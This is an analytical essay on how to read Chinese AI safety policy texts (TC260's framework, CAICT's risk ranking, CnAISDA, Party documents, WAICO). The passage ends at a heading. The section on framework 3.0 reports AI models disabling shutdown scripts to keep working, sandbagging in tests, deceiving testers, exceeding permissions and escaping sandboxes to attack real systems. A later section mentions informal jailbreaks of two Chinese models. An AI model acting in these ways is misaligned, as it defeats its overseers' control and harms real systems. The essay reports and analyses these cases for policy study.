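| Legal force | Companies must comply | None | Regulators often rely on "voluntary" standards |
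| Follow-up | Standards, tests, inspections | More statements and meetings | It may cover only part of the text |

Follow-up is the most reliable sign because it is the hardest to fake, but it can take years to appear.

The issuer of a text can be especially misleading. The CAC organizes the World Internet Conference, where in November 2025 an expert committee released a report, in Chinese and English, on AI risks to "even human survival". A Chinese scientist and a Cambridge researcher led the work, which proposed emergency measures that included halting the deployment of dangerous models. But Concordia AI noticed that the official summaries of the opening and plenary sessions barely mentioned AI and left out AI safety. Quoting the report as the regulator's view would therefore misrepresent both who wrote it and who it was written for.

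Concern about catastrophe also appears in texts that few foreigners would look at. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued in a Chinese academic journal that the State Council should have the power to suspend the development of extremely dangerous AI. His essay has no legal force, but it is hard to explain as a diplomatic message to foreigners.

### Carnegie's case that the framework is domestic

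TC260 has released a version of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The stated purpose of *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) was to carry out a Chinese diplomatic initiative and build consensus among governments, international organizations and companies. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the framework in more practical terms, as a "toolbox" that laid the groundwork for later rules.

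In October 2025 Sheehan and Singer asked whether TC260 had written version 2.0 mainly for foreigners or for Chinese institutions. They reasoned that a text for foreigners was best read as diplomacy, while one for Chinese institutions was much more likely to show what Chinese experts really thought about the risks and to predict future standards.

Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework appears to have been written mainly for Chinese readers. The first version had already led to Chinese standards, and some of them, on labeling AI-generated content, were in force by the time version 2.0 came out. TC260 also released version 2.0 during China's Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, although the United Nations General Assembly was meeting a week later. At the UN, China instead presented a document calling on other countries to copy its program for spreading AI through the economy.

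Sheehan and Singer conceded that some signs pointed to a foreign audience. Both versions of the framework came with an official English translation. In version 2.0, TC260 repeated the international purpose of version 1.0 and in a few places called on countries to share information about AI threats. Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework lets China lead by example abroad but does not prepare for any particular international agreement.

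Their argument from timing is weaker than it looks. TC260 released version 1.0 in the same week a year earlier and version 3.0 in that week a year later, so the date may just be routine. The argument from standards is much stronger, but it applies to the whole framework, which covers nearly thirty risks, and the follow-up work has so far largely left out loss of control. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported in 2025 that the final versions of the first national AI security standards dealt with current harms rather than frontier risks. A week after version 2.0 came out, TC260 issued guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, which according to Concordia AI don't explicitly address frontier risks either. A later 90-page TC260 report on AI agents mostly covers near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorized use of tools, though Concordia AI saw some concern about human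 control in the report's proposals to limit what agents can do on their own.

A document written for Chinese readers can therefore contain passages that no Chinese company has had to act on. Sheehan and Singer come close to making this point when they write that China still gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice".

Chinese experts stressed the extreme risks when they explained version 2.0 to Chinese readers. In an explainer that Sheehan and Singer cite, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, called them one of the most important updates. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Lab wrote on the CAC's website that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. Both wrote in Chinese, which makes it less likely that they were addressing foreigners, though China Daily soon repeated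 Wang's words in English.

The framework may also help Chinese companies sell their products. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow, although it is not mandatory, and expects companies that adopt it to win users' trust. More and more of those users are foreign. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a collection of visitors' notes published by the Asia Society, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) say foreign demand is driving the growth of Chinese AI companies. Winning foreign users' trust gives TC260 a commercial reason to publish in English, largely separate from diplomacy or fear of AI.

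### What changed in version 3.0

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on September 14, 2026. Version 1.0 had mentioned that AI might one day seek power and try to take control from people. Version 3.0 lists similar behavior among the present faults of AI models, next to made-up answers and vulnerability to malicious instructions. TC260 warns that to finish a task, a model may take permissions and outside resources without authorization, get around safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's orders.

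A box in the text gives examples, which TC260 attributes to industry reports. Some models altered or disabled the shutdown script to keep working after a user told them to stop. Some detected that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or covered up what they had done. Others broke out of their test environment and attacked real systems to get a better score. Triolo mentions a similar incident from the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI's GPT 6.0 escaped its sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

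TC260 also added a separate risk framework for AI agents as an appendix. In the preface, it wrote that AI had begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people should watch whether the speed and direction of change might escape human control. As in version 2.0, one of the five governance principles includes "preventing loss of control" in its title. Under that principle, TC260 calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, a list that closely follows an April 2025 statement from the Party leadership. But the opening paragraph on principles makes innovation and development the "first priority".

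Biological risk was much less prominent. Version 2.0 had warned about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and told developers to keep sensitive data from those fields out of training. In version 3.0, neither the preface nor the five principles mention biology, although TC260 does call there for research into shared rules on "catastrophic risks". Wen didn't mention biological risk in his interview either. Yet four days before the release, AI Safety in China had listed it among the regulator's concerns.

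Most signs still point to a domestic audience. The CAC's announcement, published on the state news agency Xinhua's website as *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (新华网, 2026), links the first two versions to the diplomatic initiative but describes the third as a response to new trends and problems in AI. The framework has 48 pages of Chinese followed by a full English translation. The English table of contents misspells "management" and translates the same Chinese term as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another, so foreign readers were probably not the drafters' main concern. One passage does seem written for them. It lists as a supply-chain risk that "individual countries" use export controls to cut others off from chips and software.

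*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state television report carried on China National Radio's website (央广网), does not mention loss of control. In it, an official from a CAC technical center says China needs better testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safeguards. An expert from a CAC-affiliated research academy proposes that companies assess themselves, outside organizations verify the results and regulators make spot checks. The report ends by calling China's approach a practical reference for the rest of the world.

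On the day of the release, the foreign ministry took a very different tone. Lim (2026) reports in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* that on September 14 a ministry spokesman sharply rebuked an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The essay was about the grave risks of AI, but it also described a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. Channing Lee (2026) adds in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that the ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Less than two weeks later, Xi said in Washington that AI must stay under human control.

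On September 14, a text for Chinese readers warned about self-improving AI, while a statement to foreigners was scornful. This was nearly the opposite of what Western critics often suspect, that China stresses catastrophic risk abroad and ignores it at home. The two texts are compatible if, as CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says, Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Officials who hold that view can prepare for dangerous AI and still reject an American proposal to slow down.

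Some outsiders still read version 3.0 as a diplomatic signal. AI Safety in China titled its issue on the framework "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump". The standards that follow will be a better test. According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of news reports, officials said in November that they were preparing safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Some reports linked these standards to the fear of AI escaping human control, but they give no timetable.

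### CAICT ranks the risks

TC260's framework covers many risks and grades AI systems by how capable they are, what they are used for and how widely they are used. These grades don't show whether officials should worry more about loss of control or data leaks. CAICT tried to answer that kind of question in a 58-page report in November 2025, which proposed ranking risks by how severe and how likely the harm is and how mature the technology is.

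According to Concordia AI's summary, CAICT gave the highest priority to risks that are severe, likely and already visible in current systems, but gave no examples. It ranked data leaks from chatbots in certain industries as a medium priority because they do less harm but happen often. Loss of control over a future general AI was a medium-to-low priority. CAICT considered it very severe but unlikely soon, and recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Only minor or experimental risks ranked lower.

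CAICT's ranking makes more sense as a guide to where regulators should spend their time now than as a ranking of expected harm. Regulators can test chatbots for data leaks but have few tests for loss of control. However, if a disaster would be a million times worse than a leak and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening, its expected harm is a thousand times that of a leak that is certain to happen.

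CAICT's own testing followed similar priorities. Alongside the report, it published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without changes. CAICT rated two of the models high-risk and nine medium-risk. It also observed that foreign safety tests focus on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese tests focus on compliance with Chinese laws, policies and values. The report omits biological and other weapons risks, which surprised Concordia because CAICT's president had stressed them in public.

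Readers of English could easily get a different impression of CAICT's views. In ChinAI, Ding worked from what appears to be a slide version of the same report and didn't mention the ranking in his takeaways. He was struck by how closely the report followed foreign research, and picked out its concern about "value alignment lapses". He also pointed out that CAICT's safety benchmark had narrowed. In April 2024 it tested whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity, but the update for early 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency to make things up.

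The report is good evidence of what a government think tank told Chinese officials and companies in late 2025. It may be out of date, because some of the incidents behind version 3.0 happened later. If CAICT has since decided that loss of control is more likely, the risk would rank higher under its own method.

### CnAISDA, a body for meeting foreigners

CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is the clearest example of an institution built for foreigners. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language articles and Party documents. They found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in international discussions. It debuted at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit, and the former diplomat Fu Ying introduced it in an English-language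 newspaper column. Its website was only in English, and its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. It seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

CnAISDA's name also differs by audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues suggest that this may be deliberate, to stress safety to foreigners and development at home.

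Singer and colleagues reprint both the Chinese and English versions of the document CnAISDA shared in Paris, which allows a closer comparison. Both versions mention AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, so CnAISDA did not add the strongest language only for foreigners. But the English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for such systems, while the Chinese calls only for early warning. A threshold is a more specific promise, because someone has to decide where it lies. The English also calls for fighting the manipulation of public opinion, while the Chinese mentions only false information. These differences may be a translator's choices, and both versions were for an event in Paris, so the Chinese text doesn't show what CnAISDA tells officials in Beijing.

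Singer and colleagues think the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions, but that the experts behind it are sincerely worried about AI. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and one of CnAISDA's leading figures, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024 that humanity would "be eliminated" if it did nothing about AI. Singer and colleagues count this as a domestic statement, although the conference attracts many foreigners.

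They wrote in June 2025 that the July conference would be an early test of whether CnAISDA had any influence inside China. CnAISDA did publish the successor to the companies' safety pledge in July, but like the original, it is voluntary.

A year later, Triolo argued that foreigners had been wrong to look for a single Chinese safety institute. He saw CnAISDA as one part of a growing network in which the Shanghai AI Lab builds tests for advanced models, Tsinghua and a Beijing institute study which risks matter, and CAICT and TC260 write standards. This division of work explains why CnAISDA needs few staff, but it doesn't give the network power over companies. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Lab could demand access to another company's model before its release, or that its results automatically affected regulators' decisions.

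### What regulators' contacts said at WAIC 2026

In the same Asia Society collection, Alvin Graylin reported a more skeptical view from the July 2026 conference. People close to China's regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. They paid little attention to the misuse of AI for weapons. AI companies treated safety as following government rules, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities, though some safety institutes were taking more interest in it. Graylin concluded that foreign proposals about loss of control were unlikely to make much progress, and that cooperation against criminals and terrorists who misuse AI had better prospects.

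Graylin's contacts were speaking to a foreigner, so their remarks need the same caution as a text written for foreigners. But Chinese contacts who wanted to impress a visitor would hardly tell him that their regulators cared mostly about content, which makes this part of the account more believable. Several also told him that American chip restrictions harm safety because they leave companies with less computing power for tests, a claim that served their interests better. Graylin doesn't say how many people he spoke to or where they worked.

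Triolo attended the same conference and thought that the Chinese meaning of *anquan* was beginning to widen to include loss of control and weapons. Graylin was describing regulators and companies, while Triolo concentrated on research institutes and Xi's speech, so their accounts conflict less than they seem to. Version 3.0, which TC260 wrote under the CAC's guidance only two months later, complicates Graylin's account a little. It describes loss of control in detail, which shows that the regulator's experts take the risk seriously, but the binding requirements on companies are still mainly about content.

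### Comparing Chinese and American documents

One way to avoid relying on a few striking texts is to compare many systematically. Siddiqui, Ibrahim, Loke and colleagues (2025) did this in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. The team, which included Ding and Lujain Ibrahim of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected more than 40 AI policy and corporate governance documents from the two countries and read them in the original languages. They coded which risks each document mentioned and how it proposed to govern AI, using categories adapted from AGORA, an American archive of AI laws and policies.

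They found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concern about the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of AI systems, and support for involving many kinds of organizations in governance. They recommended these areas as subjects for talks. The results are modest and plausible, and don't depend on catastrophic risk, where the evidence is most disputed.

But the headline results combine each country's documents without separating them by audience. A count of topics can therefore give a risk in a binding regulation much the same weight as the same risk in a company's statement of principles. Long nonbinding documents may also heavily influence such a count. For example, AGORA's entry for the nonbinding *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* lists ten risk factors and 18 governance strategies.

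Researchers could learn more from the same coding if they first sorted the Chinese documents into binding domestic rules, domestic guidance and texts for foreigners. Among the binding rules, the overlap on transparency would probably remain, because the 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms already requires some transparency. Any overlap on loss of control would probably be much smaller, since the Chinese texts that discuss it most fully are frameworks, reports and speeches.

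## What single lines in Party documents can show about AI risk

Analysts of Communist Party texts may write several pages about a single clause instead of counting topics across dozens of documents. The way the Party drafts and uses its main documents gives them some reason to read this closely, though it can look like overreading.

The best-known example for AI is the Third Plenum decision of July 2024. The Party's Central Committee adopts a plan of this kind about once every five years. Xi said in *Explanation of the Resolution of the Central Committee* that he led a drafting group that worked on the text for about seven months. The group received 1,911 comments from ministries, local governments, retired officials, companies and scholars, and made 221 changes. The Politburo and its Standing Committee reviewed drafts a total of five times. Many people therefore had a chance to object to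 any clause in the final text. But no clause has a single author, so outsiders can't tell whether it began as a leader's worry, a ministry's request or a compromise.

Once the Party adopts a phrase, people lower down repeat it. The Chinese title of Zhang and Li's *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China* (2025) copies the decision's clause on AI safety word for word. Zhang and Li work at an institute of industrial economics, and the grant they acknowledge was for research on global innovation chains. Some repetition leads to real work. An anonymous analyst writing for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, notes that the industry ministry quoted a 2019 Politburo session on blockchain in its blockchain guidance two years later. Leaders can also pick up phrases from lower-level documents. The 2021 ethical norms called for human control of AI, and Xi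 used nearly the same words in 2023.

### Twelve characters on AI safety

The Third Plenum decision contains some 300 reform measures, due by 2029. Its line on AI safety is 建立人工智能安全监管制度, which the official English version translates as "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, suggests "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system" as a more direct translation. The word *jianguan* (监管) covers both supervision and regulation, whereas "oversight" might mean only keeping watch.

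The line comes at the end of item 51 of 60, in the section on national security. The item starts with emergencies and disaster relief, then covers workplace accidents, food and drugs, biosafety and cybersecurity. Sheehan inferred that the drafters were thinking of large-scale threats to the public, similar to industrial disasters or epidemics. He was confident that they did not mean chatbot output, because the decision covers generative AI in a different section. The next item supports his reading. It covers organized crime, public complaints and neighborhood-level control, so drafters who saw AI safety as a matter of social order could easily have put it there.

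Alex Colville, writing for the China Media Project in September 2024, treated the two AI clauses as one and presented the oversight system as part of the Party's plan for managing generative AI. Sheehan's reading fits the text better. But Colville also considered who would carry out the line. He pointed to TC260, which had recently published instructions for removing sensitive political content from training data. Even if the drafters were thinking of disasters, much of the work could go to a committee used to dealing with content.

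Concordia AI was more optimistic than either. Its review of 2024 said that the meeting had "elevated" AI safety oversight to a national priority and that the line "will certainly be implemented", although the steps were unclear. "Certainly" is too strong for one measure among 300, especially given the delays to the promised AI law. In *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, a post on ChinaTalk, Bit Wise counted only four mentions of AI in the whole decision and did not consider AI a central focus. The other three mentions concern strategic industries, generative AI and cooperation with foreign countries.

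Sheehan became more cautious within weeks. Bit Wise quotes a social media thread in which he called the line "the clearest indication we've seen" that concern about AI safety had reached the top leadership. By late August, after reading the official commentaries, he described a "mixed picture".

### The official study guide

Two Party publishing houses, one under the Propaganda Department and one under the Organization Department, produced a book of questions and answers on the decision. Interpret: China, a Washington think tank's translation project, published excerpts as *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*. Question 97 asks why China needs the new system. The translators wrote "AI safety" in the question and "AI security" in the answer, though the Chinese term is the same.

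The answer gives three reasons for regulating AI. First, AI is developing quickly and may disrupt jobs, law, ethics, privacy and the norms of international relations. Second, regulation will help the economy, because other technologies have shown the harm of "development first, governance later". Third, China needs a regulatory system to take part in, and lead, the global governance of AI. The answer also notes that the United States, the European Union and Britain have already acted.

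They do not mention loss of control, weapons or engineered diseases, and come closest with a warning about "unpredictable" risks from a disruptive technology. Sheehan saw this gap in an official explainer that listed the same risks to jobs, privacy and international norms. Concordia instead highlighted the guide's statement that China must not sacrifice safety for growth. Both summaries are accurate, but Concordia's sentence comes from the section on economic development, where safety is mainly a condition for better growth.

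An opinion article in the *People's Daily* came closer to Western concerns. According to Sheehan, it called for research on "frontier safety technology" and for keeping general-purpose large models safe and controllable. This shows that the Party's main newspaper was willing to print this reading of the line. The guide is probably better evidence of what ordinary officials learned, since its publishers meant it to help officials carry out the decision.

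### The April 2025 study session

The Politburo, made up of the Party's top 24 officials, holds regular sessions where an expert lectures on a subject the leader has chosen. ChinaTalk's analyst describes months of preparation and up to three rehearsals. The sessions usually publicize views the leader already holds, and only sometimes come before new policy.

The Politburo study session of April 25, 2025 was the first on AI since 2018. The official summary, translated in Interpret: China's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, has six paragraphs on Xi's speech. In the one about risk, Xi called the risks of AI unprecedented and asked for faster work on laws and for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The other five deal mostly with chips, software, data, industry, talent and cooperation with developing countries.

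Xi's language on early warning has older sources. The State Council's 2017 AI plan had already ordered a system of security monitoring and early warning, and the Third Plenum decision used similar terms for biosafety, one sentence before its line on AI. The ChinaTalk analyst thought the language was new and much more specific than earlier policy statements. It resembled the document that CnAISDA had shared in Paris two months before Xi used it, and the analyst concluded that safety-minded scientists were being heard at the top. They may have been. Xi had not applied these terms to AI himself before, and his doing so gives them more authority but does not show where he got them.

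Xi used *kekong* ("controllable") in two senses. In the paragraph on risk he applied it to AI itself, and in a paragraph on technology he applied it to chips and software whose supply foreigners can't cut off.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

In March 2026 China adopted a plan that sets policy through 2030. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* found that the plan covered AI safety and governance in more depth than the previous one, but did not break sharply with the policies of 2024 and 2025. Many passages on development repeated almost word for word an August 2025 document on spreading AI through the economy. The plan mentioned artificial general intelligence briefly and carefully.

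Comparing the plan with the previous one makes the change look larger than it was. As DigiChina pointed out, this was the first five-year plan since the current kind of AI became popular, so almost any AI topic was likely to get more space. Concordia saw mostly continuity with the texts of 2024 and 2025, which are a fairer baseline.

The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) highlighted "orderly", a stock term in Party documents, from the draft plan. The Party used the word in the headline of the April 2025 summary, and in 2024 it promised "orderly development" for several industries, including aviation and new materials. The Star also reported that the draft called for refining regulations without giving details. The plan's main direction was clear before its adoption. In *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, written for the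 German think tank MERICS, Arcesati expected planners to bet heavily on AI and warned that this did not guarantee success.

### A procedure for weighing a line

These cases suggest five questions to ask before treating a line as evidence of concern about AI risk.

1. **Is it new?** Compare it with earlier texts of the same rank, then with lower-ranking ones. A familiar phrase in a higher document shows a rise in authority, while a phrase with no earlier source may show a new idea.
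2. **Where does it stand?** The section and the neighboring items help to show which problem the drafters had in mind and which agencies are likely to handle it.
3. **Who repeats it?** Newspapers and scholars are expected to repeat the Party's phrases. Repetition by an agency that will have to do something about the problem is better evidence.
4. **What budget, rule or office follows?** Check also whether the work began before the line appeared.
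5. **How much space goes to AI development?** A text with one paragraph on risk and five on growth gives some idea of what officials will favor when the two conflict.

### What followed the Third Plenum line

The line does fairly well on the first two tests. Colville traced the idea of an oversight system to Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, so it was not entirely new, but a Central Committee decision gave it much more weight in China. The line's place beside epidemics and disasters also suggests a concern broader than censorship.

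Two official documents repeated that grouping in February 2025, Concordia AI reported. A Politburo session on building "a safer China" put AI with disasters, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity. The revised National Emergency Response Plan listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, next to animal epidemics and unusual financial activity. The plan is more useful evidence because it gives officials a reason to watch for AI incidents. A think tank with close ties to China's security authorities also cited the plenum when it predicted that AI safety would be a key area of work for five years. Its essay covered misuse of AI for weapons but did not explicitly discuss loss of control.

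The new offices and rules are harder to assess.

| Date | Step | Binding on AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| July and September 2024 | Shanghai and Beijing set up local AI safety labs | No |
| September 2024 | TC260 releases its first AI Safety Governance Framework | No |
| December 2024 | Industry ministry sets up an AI standards committee with a safety group | No |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA launches in Paris | No |
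| Early 2026 | TC260 makes the safety of AI agents one of six priorities for the year | No |
| June 2026 | State Council meeting calls for better systems for AI testing and certification | Not without further rules |
| September 2026 | TC260 releases version 3.0 of its framework | No |

The plenum probably had little to do with some of these steps. Shanghai set up its lab in the same month as the decision, which suggests planning started earlier. Concordia AI had heard nothing more about the lab's activity by January 2025. Colville connected TC260's first framework to the plenum line, but TC260 tied it to Xi's 2023 initiative.

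In spring 2025 ChinaTalk's analyst wrote that the line had "yet to bear any substantive fruit". The best evidence of progress since then is a State Council meeting on June 29, 2026, chaired by Premier Li Qiang. The research firm Trivium China reported in *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) that the meeting called for holding "the bottom line on AI safety" and improving the rules on ethics, testing and certification. Trivium concluded that Beijing was preparing to control the release of models. That may be right, but new tests would support Sheehan's reading of the line only if they went beyond the existing checks on content.

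More than two years after the plenum, the line has led to a lot of planning, but binding rules for developers still mainly cover content. So far, it has changed what officials discuss and monitor more than what companies must do. This doesn't mean it has failed, since the measures in the decision are not due until 2029.

### How far should a line change a reader's mind?

Suppose a reader wants to know whether China's leaders are worried enough about catastrophic AI risk to accept somewhat slower development. Call this "real concern". A line is useful evidence only if the Party would be more likely to write it with real concern than without. The *likelihood ratio* measures the difference:

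likelihood ratio = chance of the line with real concern ÷ chance of the line without it

To update a belief, the reader multiplies its odds by this ratio. A belief of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the method and are not estimates of Chinese intentions.

| Evidence | Chance with real concern | Chance without it | Ratio | Belief, starting from 30% |
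|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase: AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable" | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 31% |
| New clause on AI safety oversight in a top Party decision | 60% | 30% | 2 | 46% |
| Binding rule by late 2026 that developers must test for loss of control | 40% | 5% | 8 | 77% |

The stock phrase is very weak evidence that Chinese leaders worry about AI risk, because they would use it almost as often if they cared only about national security and technological independence. The new clause is stronger evidence, though they may have added it to keep up with foreign governments, as the study guide partly suggests. A rule that set back their other goals would be much stronger evidence than either.

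The absence of a binding rule on loss of control by late 2026 would also be evidence. On these numbers, its likelihood ratio would be 60% divided by 95%, or about 0.63, so a reader who had reached 46% after the plenum should drop to about 35%. A reader who expected such rules to take until 2029 even if the concern were real should lower the estimate much less.

Repeated lines are easy to overcount. If a reader gave the plenum line a likelihood ratio of 2, then did the same for the study guide, a newspaper article, a scholarly paper and a think tank essay, the five doublings would multiply the odds by 32 and raise a belief of 30% to 93%. But the four later texts appeared largely because the Party had adopted the line, and their writers would probably have repeated it whether or not the leaders were worried. These texts should add very little unless they contain something the original did not,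 such as the emergency plan's instruction to monitor AI risks.

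## Two readings of China's global AI governance proposals

China's leaders also set out their views on AI risk in proposals to other governments. Between 2023 and 2026, these proposals grew from a statement of principles into an international organization with its headquarters in Shanghai. China has asked foreign governments to join, and Western analysts disagree about whether those governments should.

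### From principles to an organization

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's program of overseas investment. The Chinese text, which China (2025) later submitted to a United Nations (UN) commission, opens with a warning about risks that are hard to foresee and calls on countries to give development and *anquan* equal weight. It says companies that supply AI abroad should respect the host country's sovereignty and obey its laws. It also supports testing AI systems according to their level of risk and holding discussions within the UN about creating an international institution to govern AI.

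The 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan followed at WAIC in July 2025. Concordia AI's brief on the conference highlights the plan's safety measures, including risk assessments, emergency response, a global framework for sharing information about threats, and shared platforms for tests whose results other countries would accept. Concordia also noted that the plan came out in the conference's name, not directly from the central government, and that no agency had publicly taken charge of carrying it out. On the sidelines, leading Chinese and Western scientists signed a statement calling for red lines on AI behavior that outsiders could verify, which is stricter than any of the plan's provisions that Concordia lists.

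Premier Li Qiang used the same conference to propose what became the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Eight more countries soon joined, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) from SESEC, a European project that tracks Chinese standards. SESEC's list of 37 members includes Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Kenya, but not India or any major Western democracy.

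The law professor Konstantinos Magliveras (2026) went through the agreement article by article. WAICO may deal only with civilian AI. A council of member states decides by consensus if possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, provided that two-thirds of all members attend. The rules he describes give China no veto. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of those could then outvote the other eight. Governments, companies and individuals may all contribute money if the council approves, so Chinese AI companies could help fund the organization.

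The agreement takes effect after only three countries ratify it. With three members, at least two would have to attend a vote, and a decision would need two-thirds of those present, so one member could not carry it alone. Magliveras worried that one could, but he seems to have miscounted.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, 2026, in a decision carried by Beijing Daily. Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members. He also promised to push ahead with getting the organization running, according to the state news agency Xinhua.

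### What Xi said in Shanghai

Xi's keynote at WAIC on July 17, 2026, had four parts, on openness, risk, cultural diversity and global governance. In the official English text, he asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He had given the Politburo the same list in April 2025. Near the end of the keynote, he called for measures to "forestall loss of control".

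Rebecca Arcesati, writing in DigiChina's forum on the speech, considered this his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. In January he had raised it at a Politburo session about future technologies in general. She thought the phrase probably referred to AI systems that stop behaving as intended, but did not think it showed that Chinese leaders worried about alignment in the way Western safety researchers do.

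Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) is more suspicious, arguing that in China "human control" effectively means control by Party bodies such as the CAC. Those bodies may well be the ones in control, but that is no reason to doubt that Xi worries about losing it.

Xi ended his remarks on risk by opposing the "overstretching" of national security in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about American export controls. The same paragraph therefore contains a safety goal and a trade grievance. Readers who favor engagement tend to quote the safety goal. According to Paul Triolo's notes in Graylin and colleagues, a leading AI safety researcher joked at the conference that Xi's safety comments "could have been written by me".

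### The same clauses side by side

The best-known argument for engagement is a late 2025 commentary in *Nature*, "China is leading the world in AI governance: other countries must engage". It argues that China's commitment to regulating AI makes it well suited to lead international efforts, and that other governments should join WAICO. On the hawkish side, *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that China's proposals would strengthen governments at the expense of individual rights.

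| Subject | What China proposes | Engagement-oriented reading | Hawkish reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk testing | Shared platforms and mutual recognition of safety tests | A starting point for joint work on dangerous AI | Chinese tests focus on political content, and Chinese models are easy to misuse |
| Sovereignty | Suppliers obey local law; each country governs AI to suit its own conditions | Gives a say to countries that had little part in writing existing rules | Protects governments that censor and monitor their citizens |
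| Open-source sharing | More open models, with safety guidelines for developers | Spreads the benefits of AI and builds safety into open models | Spreads Chinese censorship and dependence on Chinese technology |
| Aid to developing countries | Training, cooperation centers, weather warnings | Meets a need that the UN also recognizes | Wins customers and diplomatic support |
| Role of the UN | An important role, with WAICO supporting its work | WAICO adds to what the UN does | WAICO competes with the UN under Chinese leadership |

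Both sides quote the Action Plan selectively. Concordia's summary covers testing, threat information and open-source safety but leaves out sovereignty, while Wang covers sovereignty, national conditions and privacy but leaves out testing. Almost the only point the two summaries share is that the plan puts the UN at the center. Someone who read only one would have a poor idea of what the other side was arguing about.

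### Testing and weak safeguards

Concordia took the Action Plan as a sign of strong support for joint testing and emergency protocols but doubted its practical effect. A year later, at WAIC 2026, Alvin Graylin found some interest in the idea. Several people he met there told him, without being asked, that they favored an international standard for safety evaluation modeled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A proposal at one session would have countries keep their own rules but agree on how to describe and report AI incidents, and accept each other's test results. The precedent was a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies on avoiding incidents at sea, which worked even though neither side trusted the other.

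Graylin also set out the skeptical case that, because Chinese regulators care mostly about content, cooperating with them might make political censorship look like an accepted part of AI safety. This risk is a good reason to limit what a joint test covers. Two countries could recognize each other's tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons and leave out its political answers.

Alex Colville replied to the Nature commentary in an article for the China Media Project, asking why a country so intent on regulating AI should have models with such weak safeguards. The project's staff had easily got dangerous instructions out of DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, in Qwen's case with a trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI closed the staff's accounts after they tried one of the same prompts.

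These were informal tests of two models, and Colville reports neither how many prompts the staff used nor how often they failed. Both models are also old by late-2026 standards. But larger comparisons by Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitor and Adam Gleave found similar results. Concordia's data support Colville even though he names Concordia among the groups that amplify China's promises.

He also cites DeepSeek's technical papers, which put its model's jailbreak rate at up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. Since Alibaba is also Chinese, this shows a problem at DeepSeek more than a national one.

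Colville's evidence seriously weakens the claim that strict regulation qualifies China to lead, because a company can obey China's rules and still release a model that helps criminals. It weakens the case for cooperation much less. If Chinese models are widely used and easy to misuse, other countries have more reason to want joint tests, and Colville himself writes that international cooperation is a must.

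### Open models

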